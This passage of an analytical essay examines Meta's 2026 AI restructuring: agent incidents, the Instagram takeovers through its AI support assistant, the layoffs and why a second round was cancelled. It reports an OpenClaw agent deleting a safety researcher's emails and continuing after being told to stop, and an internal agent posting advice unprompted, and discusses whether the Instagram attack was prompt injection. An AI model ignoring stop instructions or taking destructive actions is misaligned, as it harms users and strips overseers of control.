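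The engineer had not told the agent to post, but none of these accounts mentions an instruction *not* to, although several headlines called the agent "rogue", which suggests that it defied somebody. An agent that can write to a forum and is given a forum question may well post a reply as the last step of the task.

A clearer case of an agent ignoring instructions had occurred in February. Summer Yue, head of safety in Meta's AI division, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on her own computer. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that the agent deleted her emails and carried on when she told it to stop. Clayton described the agent in the March incident as similar to OpenClaw but running in a "secure development environment", which evidently let it post messages to the rest of the company.

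### Instagram accounts taken over through the support assistant

Meta launched its AI support assistant the same month. According to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), the assistant was meant to help users who had lost access to their accounts and had long complained that they could not reach a human. In its announcement, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety* (2026), Meta said the assistant could also prevent account takeovers by noticing suspicious combinations of changes, such as a login from a new place followed by a new password.

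Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general dated 5 June, explains what went wrong. A user who couldn't log in could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. The system should have sent the link only if the address the user gave matched the one on the account, but because of a bug it did not check this properly, so a stranger could receive the link for someone else's account. The stranger could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

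Meta reported to Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. Attackers therefore had 44 days before discovery and reached an average of about 460 accounts a day, although the pace was probably uneven.

In its Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count of 37 people there an upper bound, because some of the resets may have come from the accounts' real owners. It presumably counted the total the same way, but this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the total as a minimum, "at least 20,225". Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure. This is speculative, but the higher figure may include accounts whose passwords attackers reset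 but which they could not enter, since Meta counted only accounts without two-factor authentication.

The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora and John Bentivegna, Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Attackers also took over the Obama White House account, unused for more than nine years, and posted pro-Iranian images and messages on it, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Hackers found a way to make Meta’s AI hand over Instagram accounts*. Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, lost her account and recovered it in five to ten minutes. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* mentions that some of the stolen accounts reportedly went on sale on the dark web, but doesn't give a number. Meta's shares fell by more than 5%, which Reuters attributed to the hack.

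Meta wrote that it switched off the recovery tool on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled every outstanding reset link the flaw had produced. It then made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity and choose new passwords. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review account recovery on its other platforms.

Users kept reporting takeovers after Meta announced that the problem was solved. In Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, some developers claimed that the company had only removed a button. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's letter, but some people may have noticed only days later that they had lost an account.

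Meta says that the assistant "worked properly" and that the bug was in a separate piece of code. Security experts told Reuters that the attack was a form of prompt injection, in which someone words a message so that an AI model does something its operator never intended. If Meta's explanation is right, that term doesn't really fit, because the attackers could make an ordinary request for a reset link. By Meta's account, the assistant handled the request as designed, and the conventional software that should have refused it let it through.

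Meta's defence is therefore fair as far as the language model is concerned, but it understates the faults of the product as a whole. Anyone on the internet could talk to the assistant, and the assistant could start a password reset, so the security of an account without two-factor authentication depended on one check. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". This criticism applies to the people who designed the system, even if the model never made a mistake.

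A human support worker might also have sent some of those links. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, compared the attack to the scams that have always targeted people. But a support team getting hundreds of requests a day to send links to unfamiliar addresses would have had a decent chance of noticing a pattern.

### Did AI write the faulty code?

At a conference in Budapest on 4 June, Gergely said that AI had written the faulty code and that AI, not people, had reviewed it. He repeated the claim in his newsletter that month, citing people inside Meta. He also blamed understaffing, saying that Instagram's Trust and Safety team, which would normally watch for such attacks, had lost about half its staff to layoffs and to the unit producing training data.

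No public document supports the claim that AI wrote the code. In its letter, Meta blames a bug but doesn't say who or what wrote it. Owen (2026), in *The Instagram Breach Is Documented. 'AI Wrote the Code' Is Not*, compared the conference talk with the public record and found no source for the claim other than Gergely's unnamed contacts. Owen also points out that programmers were making the same mistake, failing to compare two email addresses, long before language models existed.

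Gergely states his conclusion more confidently than the details behind it. He writes that code changes written by AI and reviewed only by AI had been very common at Meta for two months, and that the change behind the takeovers "looked like one of these". His contacts may have had good reasons for thinking so, but a resemblance is much weaker evidence than a record of who submitted and approved the change.

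The dates also fit his explanation poorly. Attackers were exploiting the flaw by 17 April, so the faulty code was already running by then. He was writing in mid-June, so his two months of AI-only reviews began at about the time of the first attacks. He dates the transfers to late April, and the layoffs came on 20 May. Even if the first transfers happened earlier in April, as other reports say, a depleted team had little time to let the bug through before the attacks began.

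The loss of staff is a much better explanation for why Meta took six weeks to notice. Gergely's impression is that the company found out only when users complained on social media. That would not be surprising if half the people who watch for account takeovers had left by late May.

AI may still have written the code. Agents eventually submitted half of all code changes at Meta. If their share was similar when this code was written, there was about an even chance that AI wrote it, before considering any evidence about the code itself. But if AI writes half of a company's code, it will also cause many of the company's bugs, even if it makes mistakes no more often than people do. Evidence that AI-written code lacks such checks more often, or that a human reviewer would have spotted the problem, would strengthen the case for blaming AI.

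Meta could settle the question of authorship fairly easily, since its internal review of the incident should identify the change and its reviewers. After a seven-hour outage of all its services in 2021, it published an explanation and an apology. Gergely noted that by mid-June it had published neither for the Instagram takeovers.

He also suspects a link to the departure of Guy Rosen, Meta's chief information security officer, but offers only the timing as evidence. Rosen told colleagues on 2 June that he was leaving.

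### People as a safeguard

In the March exposure, the agent's advice affected the data only because a person followed it. This complicates the conclusion that Meta needed more people checking its AI systems, since a reviewer who is busy or used to agents being right doesn't add much protection.

Fixed limits outside the language model would probably have stopped both failures. The forum could have held the agent's post until the engineer approved it, and the reset system could have refused any address that was not on the account. These limits work equally well against careless agents, careless employees and liars. Meta's infrastructure engineers were asking for something similar in June.

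But someone has to think of the limits first and notice when one is missing. That takes people who know the system and have time to examine it, and Project OT would have left Meta with fewer of them. The best evidence from either case for keeping such people is the six weeks that passed before Meta discovered the Instagram flaw. That evidence would be stronger if anyone outside Meta knew how many of them had already left when the attacks began.

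Neither failure shows whether the plan's main bet on small teams would have worked. The forum agent was helping an engineer who was still employed. The Instagram assistant can't have replaced many employees, because it served customers in an area where Meta had offered little human help.

Two reported failures also aren't enough to calculate a failure rate. Meta's agents must have answered many questions that spring without exposing anything, and employees cause serious failures without AI. The 2021 outage, which Gergely considers Meta's worst before the Instagram takeovers, came from an error in network settings.

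The Instagram case is also unlikely to have influenced Zuckerberg's decision to call off planning for the November round. According to its own filing, Meta discovered the takeovers 12 days after he made that decision.

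## The May layoffs, the cancelled November round and staffing since

Meta's staff first learned of the layoffs from the press, then waited to find out who would lose their jobs. While they waited, attackers were taking over Instagram accounts unnoticed.

### From the first report to the confirmed cut

On Friday 13 March Reuters reported, citing three people, that Meta was planning large layoffs. SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026) summarised Reuters as saying the cuts were meant to offset the cost of AI infrastructure and prepare for AI agents to take over more of the company's processes. Executives had not decided the size or date of the cuts.

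Accounts of that report differ on its main figure. SiliconANGLE wrote that Meta might lay off "as much as 20%" of its staff, while Politis gives the figure as 20% or more. Politis's figure fits better with the internal projection of layoffs at least as big as the earlier 25%.

Meta called the report "speculative". That was defensible for the number, since nobody had settled on one. But executives had been planning a restructuring since January, so any employee who took the word as a denial was mistaken.

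In April Meta told staff in a memo that it would lay off around 10% of them, or about 8,000 people, the following month. Reuters reported that the layoffs would take place on 20 May and that Meta planned further reductions later in the year. Employees therefore knew that a second round was planned, but not how large it might be, a month before Zuckerberg called it off.

On 29 April Meta (2026) reported that first-quarter revenue had grown 33% from a year earlier, to $56.3 billion. Zuckerberg could blame the 2022 layoffs on shrinking revenue, but the 2026 layoffs came during the company's fastest growth in years, so employees had more reason to attribute them to AI.

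Meta had told everybody how many people it would lay off, but not which ones. If each member of a team of 15 had an independent 10% chance of losing their job, there would be about a one in five chance (0.9¹⁵) that the team lost nobody. Layoffs usually fall more heavily on some teams than on others, so more than a fifth of such teams must have lost nobody, but few people could have been sure in April that theirs would be one of them.

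### Protests and the Pulse survey

Employees posted a large number of complaints on the internal network, and some confronted Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Many were especially angry about the recording software, which Meta announced during the wait. Reuters wrote in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* that by 19 May employees were in "open revolt".

The Pulse survey reflects a broader range of employees than the posts, because people who write angry posts are rarely typical. Favourable answers fell from 74% to 55%. If nobody switched to a favourable answer, about a quarter of the employees who had been favourable changed their minds (19 ÷ 74). The fall is too large to be due to chance, even if only a few thousand people answered.

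These figures only partly support the description "open revolt", since more than half of the answers were still favourable. A loud minority may have been in revolt while a much larger group quietly lost confidence. The two percentages don't show how much of the fall came from the layoffs, because Meta was also recording and transferring employees in the same months.

Some employees responded by trying to organise. In September, Meta agreed to give the union Prospect access to all its UK staff and to tell them about their right to join (Collins, 2026, *Meta gives Prospect Union access to UK employees ahead of new deadline*). Access lets a union talk to employees and recruit them, but it does not oblige the company to bargain over layoffs or anything else.

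The deadline in that headline apparently comes from the Employment Rights Act 2025, a British law, so the agreement is weak evidence that Meta was giving in to its staff. Meta may just have been preparing for rules that would soon apply to other employers too.

### 18 to 20 May

Gale, the head of human resources, sent staff her memo about the 7,000 transfers on Monday 18 May. Bloomberg published an account of the memo at 4 p.m. California time that day. Michigan Public, citing Reuters, reported that the transferred employees would join four new teams building AI tools and apps.

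On Tuesday night, hours before the layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round.

On Wednesday Meta went ahead with the first round of layoffs. Erica Sackin, a company spokesperson, confirmed that day that Meta had notified the people it was laying off. Between the layoffs and the transfers, about 15,000 employees, nearly one in five, lost or changed jobs in three days.

There is no sign that Zuckerberg's decision made the first round smaller. In April Meta had announced a cut of around 10%, and it carried out a cut of that size. Stopping on Tuesday night would have been awkward, since Meta had already chosen whom to lay off and had announced the transfers the day before. The November round was much easier to drop because Meta had not yet decided whom to lay off, or even how many people.

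Zuckerberg's comments to staff after the layoffs support Reuters' account that he dropped the November round, but they don't confirm which night he decided or show why.

### Who lost their jobs, and what it cost

Sackin would not tell reporters which teams were growing or shrinking. The layoffs affected managers disproportionately. Gergely's contacts described heavy losses in the team that protects Instagram accounts, although he did not separate layoffs from transfers.

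In July, 26 employees sued Meta, claiming that it had used AI to select people for layoffs and had disproportionately picked those on medical, parental or family leave, according to CBS News' *26 Meta workers sue over alleged AI-aided layoffs*.

Software could produce such a pattern without anyone intending it. A tool that ranked engineers by the work they had finished in the past six months would place someone who had spent four of those months on parental leave near the bottom, unless somebody corrected for the absence. A manager with a spreadsheet could make the same mistake, so the pattern would not prove that AI was involved.

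Twenty-six people are also not enough to establish the pattern. If 2,000 employees had been on leave, for example, a 10% cut made without regard to leave would still have included about 200 of them. A useful test would compare the share of people on leave who lost their jobs with the share of similar colleagues at work who did. Meta has the records needed for this comparison, and the plaintiffs may be able to obtain them through the court.

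For the second quarter, Meta (2026) recorded $1.18 billion in severance expenses for the May layoffs, or about $147,500 for each of the 8,000 people laid off. Individual payments must have varied a good deal, since severance normally depends on salary, length of service and national law.

Meta would recover the severance in about four and a half months, at the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for an average employee. The severance was also small compared with the company's investment in AI. For 8,000 people, it cost about as much as three and a half days of Meta's capital expenditure, its spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, which was $31.1 billion in the same quarter.

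### "Company-wide" and "this year"

After the layoffs, Zuckerberg told the remaining staff in a memo that he did "not expect other company-wide layoffs this year" and promised them more stability. The headline of Gupta (2026), *Zuckerberg rules out more Meta layoffs in 2026*, is stronger than what he wrote, which was a forecast that covered only company-wide layoffs and only that year.

Cuts limited to a single unit or country would not be "company-wide". Meta could also dismiss people as poor performers, as it did with about 5% of its staff in early 2025, and say that these dismissals were not layoffs. At Meta's size after May, another 5% would be more than 3,000 people. Closing vacancies and moving people to other teams would not count as layoffs either.

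"This year" meant a little over seven months from the date of the layoffs. That was a relief to employees who feared losing their jobs in November, but it was less useful to anyone deciding whether to buy a house or turn down another job offer, because Zuckerberg gave no indication of what he expected in 2027.

Zuckerberg may have had good reasons to be vague. He would have had to break a promise of no layoffs if business worsened, and he had already misjudged the future in 2022. But when he wrote the memo, he knew that Meta had been planning a second round until very recently. Most of his readers knew only what Reuters had reported in April, and could not tell whether he had cancelled those later reductions or postponed them.

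Meta also improved office perks, and Zuckerberg announced more money for team-building and acknowledged concerns about managers' increased workloads, according to Gupta. These measures addressed some of the effects of the restructuring, but better perks were unlikely to win over employees who thought the company was training their replacements.

By late August Meta was making a similar case to the public. It ran an advertisement about "betting on people", and Zuckerberg published a long essay on the future of AI. According to Politis, Reuters described both as part of a public relations campaign presenting Meta as a company that gives workers more power instead of automating their jobs.

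The campaign is poor evidence of Meta's plans for its own staff. Its message is compatible with Project OT, in which a few people would have directed many agents and each become more powerful as a result. It does not show how many such people Meta would want to employ.

### Headcount since May

Meta's reported headcount on 30 June was 75,472, only 1% lower than a year earlier. This total still included about 8,000 people whom Meta had just laid off. The 2022 total had also included recently laid-off staff.

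| Date | Reported headcount | Laid off in May but still counted | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 78,865 | none | 78,865 |
| 31 March 2026 | 77,986 | none | 77,986 |
| 30 June 2026 | 75,472 | about 8,000 | about 67,500 |

The figure in the last column fell by about 14% in six months, more than the 10% in the headlines. This in effect reversed two years of hiring, ending almost exactly at Meta's headcount at the end of 2023, when the previous layoffs were complete. Meta's business was much larger by then, though, with revenue in the first half of 2026 equal to 87% of revenue in the whole of 2023.

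The layoffs explain only part of the decline in headcount. Reported headcount fell by about 2,500 between the end of March and the end of June, even though the June count still included nearly everyone laid off in May. It had fallen by about 900 in the first quarter, so more people were leaving for other reasons, Meta was hiring fewer, or both.

Resignations are an obvious possibility given the fall in morale, but they can't be separated from the other causes using the totals alone. Meta had closed 6,000 vacancies that spring, and a company that stops filling jobs shrinks even if people resign at the usual rate. It may also have pushed out more poor performers, as the plan intended. The figure of 8,000 is also rounded, which could account for a few hundred of the missing people.

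Meta's cost of paying staff in shares rose 58% from a year earlier, to $7.7 billion for the quarter, while headcount fell slightly. That averages about $100,000 per employee for the three months, up from roughly $63,000 a year before. Individual amounts varied enormously, because Meta was offering a few AI researchers packages worth many millions. The cost had already risen by about 45% in the first quarter, before the layoffs, so the retention awards that came with them can't fully explain the increase.

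In early September Gergely described a company stuck with low morale and a culture that had "turned mercenary". The share figures are compatible with this, since Meta was paying more to staff who had become less happy. But rivals were also competing hard for AI engineers, so Meta would have had to pay its best people well even if the restructuring had been popular.

Most of the laid-off employees were due to drop out of Meta's headcount by the end of September. If all of them had done so, and hiring had matched other departures over the summer, Meta would then have had about 67,500 employees. If the second quarter's net loss of staff had continued instead, it would have had about 65,000.

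Cutting staff did little to reduce Meta's costs. Meta (2026) reported third-quarter costs and expenses of $51.6 billion, up 68% from a year earlier, and a 37% fall in operating profit despite a 26% rise in revenue. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributed the fall in profit to legal settlements and AI spending. Assuming an annual cost of $400,000 per employee, the 8,000 people laid off in May would have cost about $800 million that quarter, or 1.6% of the total.

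### November and the year ahead

No company-wide round of layoffs was reported in November. Meta began smaller cuts in France, where it planned to eliminate about a hundred jobs, a third of its staff there, according to Erculisse (2026) in *Meta licencie un tiers de ses emplois en France*.

Meta was using a voluntary departure plan there, in which people apply to leave in return for a payment, although the French headline refers to laying off a third of its employees. Erculisse describes the payments as large enough to attract attention. A voluntary plan is gentler than the notices of 20 May, but it gives the employer less control over who leaves, and the people most willing to take the money are often those who can easily find another job.

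The French plan affects a hundred people, about 0.15% of Meta's workforce, so it is far smaller than the round executives had once scheduled for the same month. It is consistent with Zuckerberg's memo, because it covers only one country and the memo's wording was "company-wide". Even so, an employee in Paris could have read the memo in the summer and learned in the autumn that a third of local jobs would be cut.

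It is unknown whether Meta will return to larger cuts in 2027. Reuters could not determine the company's plans for further restructuring in August, and Zuckerberg's forecast covers only the period to 31 December.

There are reasons to expect more cuts. Operating profit fell from 40% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 20% a year later, and by November Meta had raised its forecast for 2026 capital expenditure to between $135 billion and $145 billion. Laying off another 8,000 people would save little by comparison, but executives under pressure to show discipline may do it anyway. Better agents would also make it easier for them to argue that the remaining staff could cope.

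Meta also has reasons to avoid another large round of layoffs. It has already lost about one in seven of the employees it had at the start of the year, and another large round would undo much of its months of work to repair morale. How well the agents work may matter more than either consideration. Zuckerberg told staff in July that he expected the technology to improve within three to six months. That period ends in January 2027, just after his forecast about layoffs runs out.

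## Why Meta called off the second round

Reuters could not determine what changed Zuckerberg's mind on the night of 19 May. In the passage Gergely quotes, it cited one internal document and wrote that "Zuckerberg blinked" and that Meta called off planning for the November cuts. It added that employees were by then in open revolt. According to Politis, Reuters also reported that internal data was beginning to suggest that agents' abilities fell short, and that some investors were questioning the returns on Meta's AI spending. These reports describe the circumstances of Zuckerberg's decision but not his reasons, although "blinked" hints that he gave way to pressure.

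Other outlets inferred a cause from the order of events. People Matters' *Meta layoffs* says in its headline that Zuckerberg stopped the round "after AI underperformed", but the evidence it cites, Bosworth's output figures and a July staff meeting, came after the decision. The Next Web wrote that Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan "when the technology did not deliver", but added a few paragraphs later that Reuters could not establish the reason. Shanklin's verdict that the AI wasn't good enough comes from the subheading of his Engadget story. In the article, he wrote only that weak results "may have been" one reason, and he also pointed to the staff backlash.

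There are four main candidates: disappointing agents, angry staff, money, and Meta's own account, in which the November round was never a commitment.

### Did the agents fall short?

Before the decision, infrastructure teams had warned about reliability in March and about disruptive, under-supervised agents in April. Those warnings might have made Zuckerberg nervous about running Meta's services with far fewer people. But they concerned safety, and dangerous agents can still save a lot of labour.

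Bosworth posted the better-known figures, 220% more code changes but only 36% more feature changes, about two weeks after the decision. Meta's leaders may well have seen similar numbers earlier, since such a large gap between annual growth rates does not develop in two weeks, and Bosworth, as chief technology officer, could presumably see the data before he wrote about it. But nobody has shown that these figures, or earlier versions of them, reached Zuckerberg before 19 May.

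Zuckerberg's most direct comment came at a staff meeting on 2 July. Reuters heard a recording, and the Jerusalem Post published its report as *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. He told employees that over "at least the last four months" the development of agents hadn't "really accelerated in the way that we expected". Four months before the meeting was early March, eleven weeks before he cancelled the November round. He quite likely had some doubts when he cancelled it, but he was speaking in retrospect, and slow progress is much easier to recognise after four months than after eleven weeks.

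Retellings have also made Zuckerberg's remarks sound worse for agents than they were. According to Reuters, the bets that had not "come to fruition yet" were on Meta's new structure. Shanklin applied the phrase to Meta's investment in agents, as did The Jerusalem Post's subheading for the Reuters text. Zuckerberg was partly criticising his own management, saying that the reorganisation had not been as "clean" as it could have been and that executives had miscalculated the timing.

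Meta's statements to investors before the decision suggest that its leaders did not think the agents were failing. On the earnings call of 29 April, Li spoke of "accelerating output from our engineers" and described a world in which employees manage agents that run experiments and build products (Meta, 2026). Finance chiefs have good reason to be upbeat on such calls, so her remarks don't reveal much about private doubts. But if Meta's leaders had concluded by then that the agents were failing, she was taking a considerable risk by praising the results.

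Weak agents could explain why Zuckerberg called off the second round but let the first go ahead, because a 10% cut required the agents to take over much less work. By Bosworth's figures, Meta could manage after the May layoffs, but a team could not manage after a 60% cut. This weakens another objection to the explanation, which is that agents unable to replace the people Meta might lay off in November could hardly replace the 8,000 it was about to lay off the next morning.

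The date is a bigger problem, because the November round was still almost six months away and Meta had not settled its size. Planning takes few resources, so an executive who doubted the agents in May could have let it continue and decided in October, when he would have known much more. Disappointment with agents is a good reason to postpone or shrink a round of layoffs, but it doesn't explain why Zuckerberg needed to settle the matter that night.

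### Angry staff and the people Meta wanted to keep

Meta may have called off the second round so that Zuckerberg could reassure the remaining staff. The following day, after the layoffs, he told them in a memo that he did not expect other company-wide layoffs that year. He could not honestly have written this while teams were planning the November round. This explanation fits the timing better than any of the others, but it is an inference from the order of events, and no document confirms it.

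Employees were clearly angry before 19 May, as they had been protesting about the coming layoffs and the recording software for weeks. It is less clear how precisely Zuckerberg knew how angry they were. The Pulse survey is the best measure of their anger, but he may not have had the results yet.

Resignations are a more practical concern than anger for a company about to lay off thousands of people. Gergely argues that large layoffs drive out the employees a company most wants to keep. Once leaders treat the "bottom" 20% to 40% of the workforce as redundant, he writes, very few people feel safe, and the best engineers get offers from AI developers and other big technology companies. Those without good alternatives stay, along with some who are there only for the money.

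Suppose a unit has 100 engineers, 20 of whom it can't easily replace. Over six months of waiting for a second round, a quarter of those 20 find other jobs, but only one in 20 of the other 80 do. The unit loses nine people, which looks harmless in a headcount report and saves Meta about $1.3 million in severance at the May average, but five of the nine are engineers it can't easily replace. Such losses would have been especially damaging under Project OT, which depended on small groups of excellent people.

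Gergely's account of how people behave is persuasive, and he says Meta's earlier layoffs had the same effect. But he gives no figures for how many of the engineers Meta most valued resigned in 2026, and he was writing about a wave of departures that he thinks the May layoffs and transfers set off. His account leaves open whether Zuckerberg expected those departures.

If he was giving in to a revolt, he did so only in part. Meta had announced 7,000 transfers the day before, and it kept recording employees' screens for another month, pausing only when the security problem came to light. It could have dropped that programme earlier without losing any savings on staff. At the July meeting, Bosworth said that a review of the incident had indicated that no employee data was included in AI training. If he meant all the recordings, the programme had upset a large part of the workforce without yet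 improving any agents.

This pattern looks more like a limited concession than a reversal. Reuters wrote in July that Zuckerberg and other executives were trying to moderate some of the changes "without fundamentally changing course", and that some employees doubted his assurance about layoffs.

### Would cancelling layoffs have saved money?

Meta linked the May layoffs to the cost of AI. On the April call, Li said that a leaner company would move faster and help "offset the substantial investments we're making". She also raised the forecast for 2026 capital expenditure by $10 billion, to between $125 billion and $145 billion, mainly because she expected components to cost more. Fortune (2026) highlighted her admission that Meta had "continued to underestimate our compute needs". Meta's contractual commitments, which include deals to rent computing capacity from other companies, had grown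 by $107 billion in one quarter.

Investors were not reassured. Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley asked Zuckerberg what he was watching to make sure the spending would earn a healthy return. Zuckerberg called it a "very technical question". He said he would look first at the quality of Meta's models, then at how products grew, then at revenue. He had no "very precise plan" for how each product would grow from month to month, he said. Barchart described a significant negative market reaction to the results, although revenue and profit had beaten expectations. This was three weeks before Zuckerberg called off the November round, so investor pressure could have influenced his decision.

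But a shortage of money for data centres would be a reason to go ahead with the November layoffs, since they would have saved some. The table shows roughly how much, using the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for an average employee. That figure may be too low, since share-based pay alone cost about $100,000 per employee in the second quarter, so the table also shows the savings at $800,000 a year.

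| People laid off in November | Saved per year at $400,000 each | Share of $130 billion | Saved per year at $800,000 each | Share of $130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | $3.2 billion | 2.5% | $6.4 billion | 4.9% |
| 12,000 | $4.8 billion | 3.7% | $9.6 billion | 7.4% |
| 24,000 | $9.6 billion | 7.4% | $19.2 billion | 14.8% |

The middle row is an illustration based on the human-resources projection of 25%, and the last row is the top of the range implied by Gergely's guess. At $400,000 per person, laying off 12,000 people would have saved less than half of the $10 billion that Li added to the capital expenditure forecast in April. Even dismissing all of the roughly 67,500 people who remained after May would have saved $27 billion, about a fifth of the year's spending on AI infrastructure.

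The saving looks more useful when compared with Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure. Politis reports that analysts expected infrastructure spending to consume all the cash the business generates in 2026. Free cash flow was only $784 million in the second quarter, according to Meta (2026). Laying off 12,000 people would have saved about $1.2 billion a quarter, more than doubling that amount.

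The saving would have come too late for 2026, though. At the average severance Meta recorded for the May layoffs, laying off 12,000 people would have cost about $1.8 billion. Meta would have saved $0.8 billion in pay by the end of the year, even if it had stopped paying them on 1 November. So cancelling the round improved the 2026 accounts by about $1 billion but made the 2027 accounts worse by several times as much. Zuckerberg was spending over $10 billion a month on infrastructure, so he is unlikely to have cancelled the layoffs to save $1 billion.

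Cutting staff might have looked like poor value for two other reasons. First, replacing more people with agents would presumably have raised Meta's computing costs. Meta listed the fees it pays to use other companies' AI models among the main reasons its expenses grew in the second quarter, though it didn't give an amount. Second, layoffs can reduce revenue. Meta's revenue for 2026 should come to about $256 billion, so if losing 12,000 people had reduced it by 2%, Meta would have lost more than it saved.

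Meta could also look for a few billion dollars in savings elsewhere. Fortune reported that Reality Labs lost $4.03 billion in the first quarter. In October Meta said it expected the division's losses to narrow from $18–19 billion in 2026 to about $15 billion in 2027, according to AlphaSense's *Meta Platforms Inc Earnings* (2026). That reduction would save nearly as much as laying off 12,000 people.

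Later events also suggest that money wasn't the deciding factor. Free cash flow fell to minus $2.1 billion in the third quarter, from $10.6 billion a year earlier, Gerut reported, and investors still wanted to know how the spending would benefit them. If Meta had been basing staffing decisions on a shortage of cash, it would have had more reason to lay people off in November than in May. It announced no company-wide round, although Zuckerberg's memo had made one awkward. The underlying business was also doing better than the quarter's 37% fall in operating profit suggests, because profit would have risen 11% without a $9.9 billion legal charge.

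### Meta's account

Meta told Reuters that its teams had been modelling scenarios and that nobody had assumed the company would carry out all of them. If so, Zuckerberg stopped the modelling on 19 May before it had led to a decision.

This fits the unsettled size of the November round. It also fits what Li told investors in April, when Youssef Squali of Truist Securities asked how much of the 10% cut came from AI making work more efficient and how much from a need to "stay fit". Li gave no breakdown, but said Meta did not know what its best size would be in future and would keep evaluating its structure.

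Li added that Meta was inclined to use AI tools to build "even more products and services" than before. That is a reason to keep staff even if the agents work well. If an engineer with agents can finish 36% more work, Meta can employ fewer engineers or launch more products, and a company with fast-growing revenue may well prefer to launch more products. Zuckerberg made a similar case to investors on 29 July. He named three recent apps, Instagram Instants, Forum and Seller, while describing how AI was speeding up product development, and said Meta planned to build more because he expected new apps to become much easier to ship.

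But Li was defending a layoff of 8,000 people when she said this, so the preference for more products had not prevented the first round. Calling the November round a scenario explains why it was easy to drop, but scenario planning can continue for months without committing anyone to anything, and Meta has not said why Zuckerberg stopped it just before the layoffs. The company also had a date for the second round and has confirmed that it had a two-stage plan, which is more definite than a set of hypothetical cuts.

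### How the July forecast is faring

At the July meeting, Zuckerberg also said he expected Meta to begin seeing more significant benefits from its AI investments within three to six months, or between early October 2026 and early January 2027.

The forecast is so vague that he can hardly be wrong. "AI investments" includes everything from better ad targeting to new consumer products, and four weeks later he was already telling investors that these investments were "accelerating every major part of our core business". That sounds quite different from his message to employees, but the two are compatible, since agents can help a great deal and still fall short of what executives had hoped for in January. He was speaking first to staff who resented the push for AI and then to investors who wanted it to pay off, and he chose his emphasis to suit each audience.

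Meta published its third-quarter results on 21 October, within the forecast period, but they cover the three months to 30 September and so can't be used to test the forecast. Zuckerberg said in the release that "our investments are paying off" and that the company was "seeing velocity across the board". Meta had just launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model, meaning one that competes with the most capable in the world.

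Meta's clearest success with AI agents was outside the company. More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse, its new AI agent for consumers, in a month and a half, according to Global News' *Meta’s AI strategy focused on Muse growth as legal challenges dent earnings* (2026). AlphaSense adds that about 2.5 million of them used it on a given day, and that Meta thought its new AI businesses could start bringing in revenue in 2027. This fast start suggests that Meta's agents have become good enough for many people to use on ordinary tasks such as shopping.

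It does not show that agents can run Meta with fewer employees. An agent that buys shoes has a much easier job than one that maintains Instagram, and the shopper will notice if the wrong shoes arrive. AlphaSense's summary of the call includes no figure for what agents do inside the company, though it may have left one out. The closest evidence from the forecast period is the automated testing that Meta's engineers described on 29 October. That testing helps with one bottleneck, but it doesn't show whether the number of new features has caught up with the amount of code.

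The forecast is doing well on the broad reading, but there is too little evidence to judge it on the narrower reading that matters for Project OT. The results for October to December will be the first to cover most of the forecast period. Meta has said it will give more detail about its 2027 budget when it presents them.

### Which explanations fit together

Disappointing agents, angry staff and an unfinished plan could all have played a part. Meta stood to gain less from a second round if the agents were doing less than executives had expected, and to lose more if its best engineers were likely to leave. Nobody had fixed the number of layoffs, so Zuckerberg could drop the round without undoing anything. The likely saving was equal to about 2% of revenue, so moderate worries about the agents and about losing engineers would have been enough, even if he did not believe that the agents had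 failed or that the company was about to fall apart.

Money gave Zuckerberg little reason to cancel the second round, though it helps explain why executives wanted one.

The staff explanation seems somewhat stronger than the one about agents, mainly because it fits the timing. The decision came on the eve of the layoffs, when Zuckerberg needed something reassuring to tell the people who were staying. Doubts about agents may have made that promise easier to give. But this is a judgment about plausibility, and a single message from Zuckerberg that evening could overturn it.

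The evidence therefore does not establish that Meta cancelled the round because its AI was not good enough, or that employees forced Zuckerberg to retreat. It also does not justify ruling out weak agents as a factor, since his remarks in July suggest that progress had disappointed him, or should have, since March.

Reuters found that Meta stopped planning one round of cuts, but not that it had given up on small teams and agents, so TechSpot's headline that the whole plan "imploded" goes too far. Shanklin writes that Zuckerberg may only have paused the second round, and People Matters describes the transformation as "on hold, not abandoned". They may be right, but nobody has produced a document showing that Meta intends to resume the layoffs.

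## How Meta's case compares with other companies that cut staff and cited AI

Meta abandoned its deeper cuts before their effects could be seen. Block, which runs the payment services Square and Cash App, made cuts of that size in February 2026, so it is the closest thing to a test of Project OT. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, and Commonwealth Bank of Australia used AI more narrowly, to answer customers, and both later gave some of that work back to people.

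| Company | Work AI was to take over | Jobs affected | What the company reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Work across the company, above all software development | Over 4,000 | About four people rehired by mid-March |
| Klarna | Customer-service chats | Work equal to 700 full-time agents | Some hiring of people for customer service |
| Commonwealth Bank | Simple phone enquiries | 45 | All 45 cuts |
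| Meta | Much of the daily work of thousands of staff | About 8,000 laid off in May | Planning for the November round |

### Block went through with it

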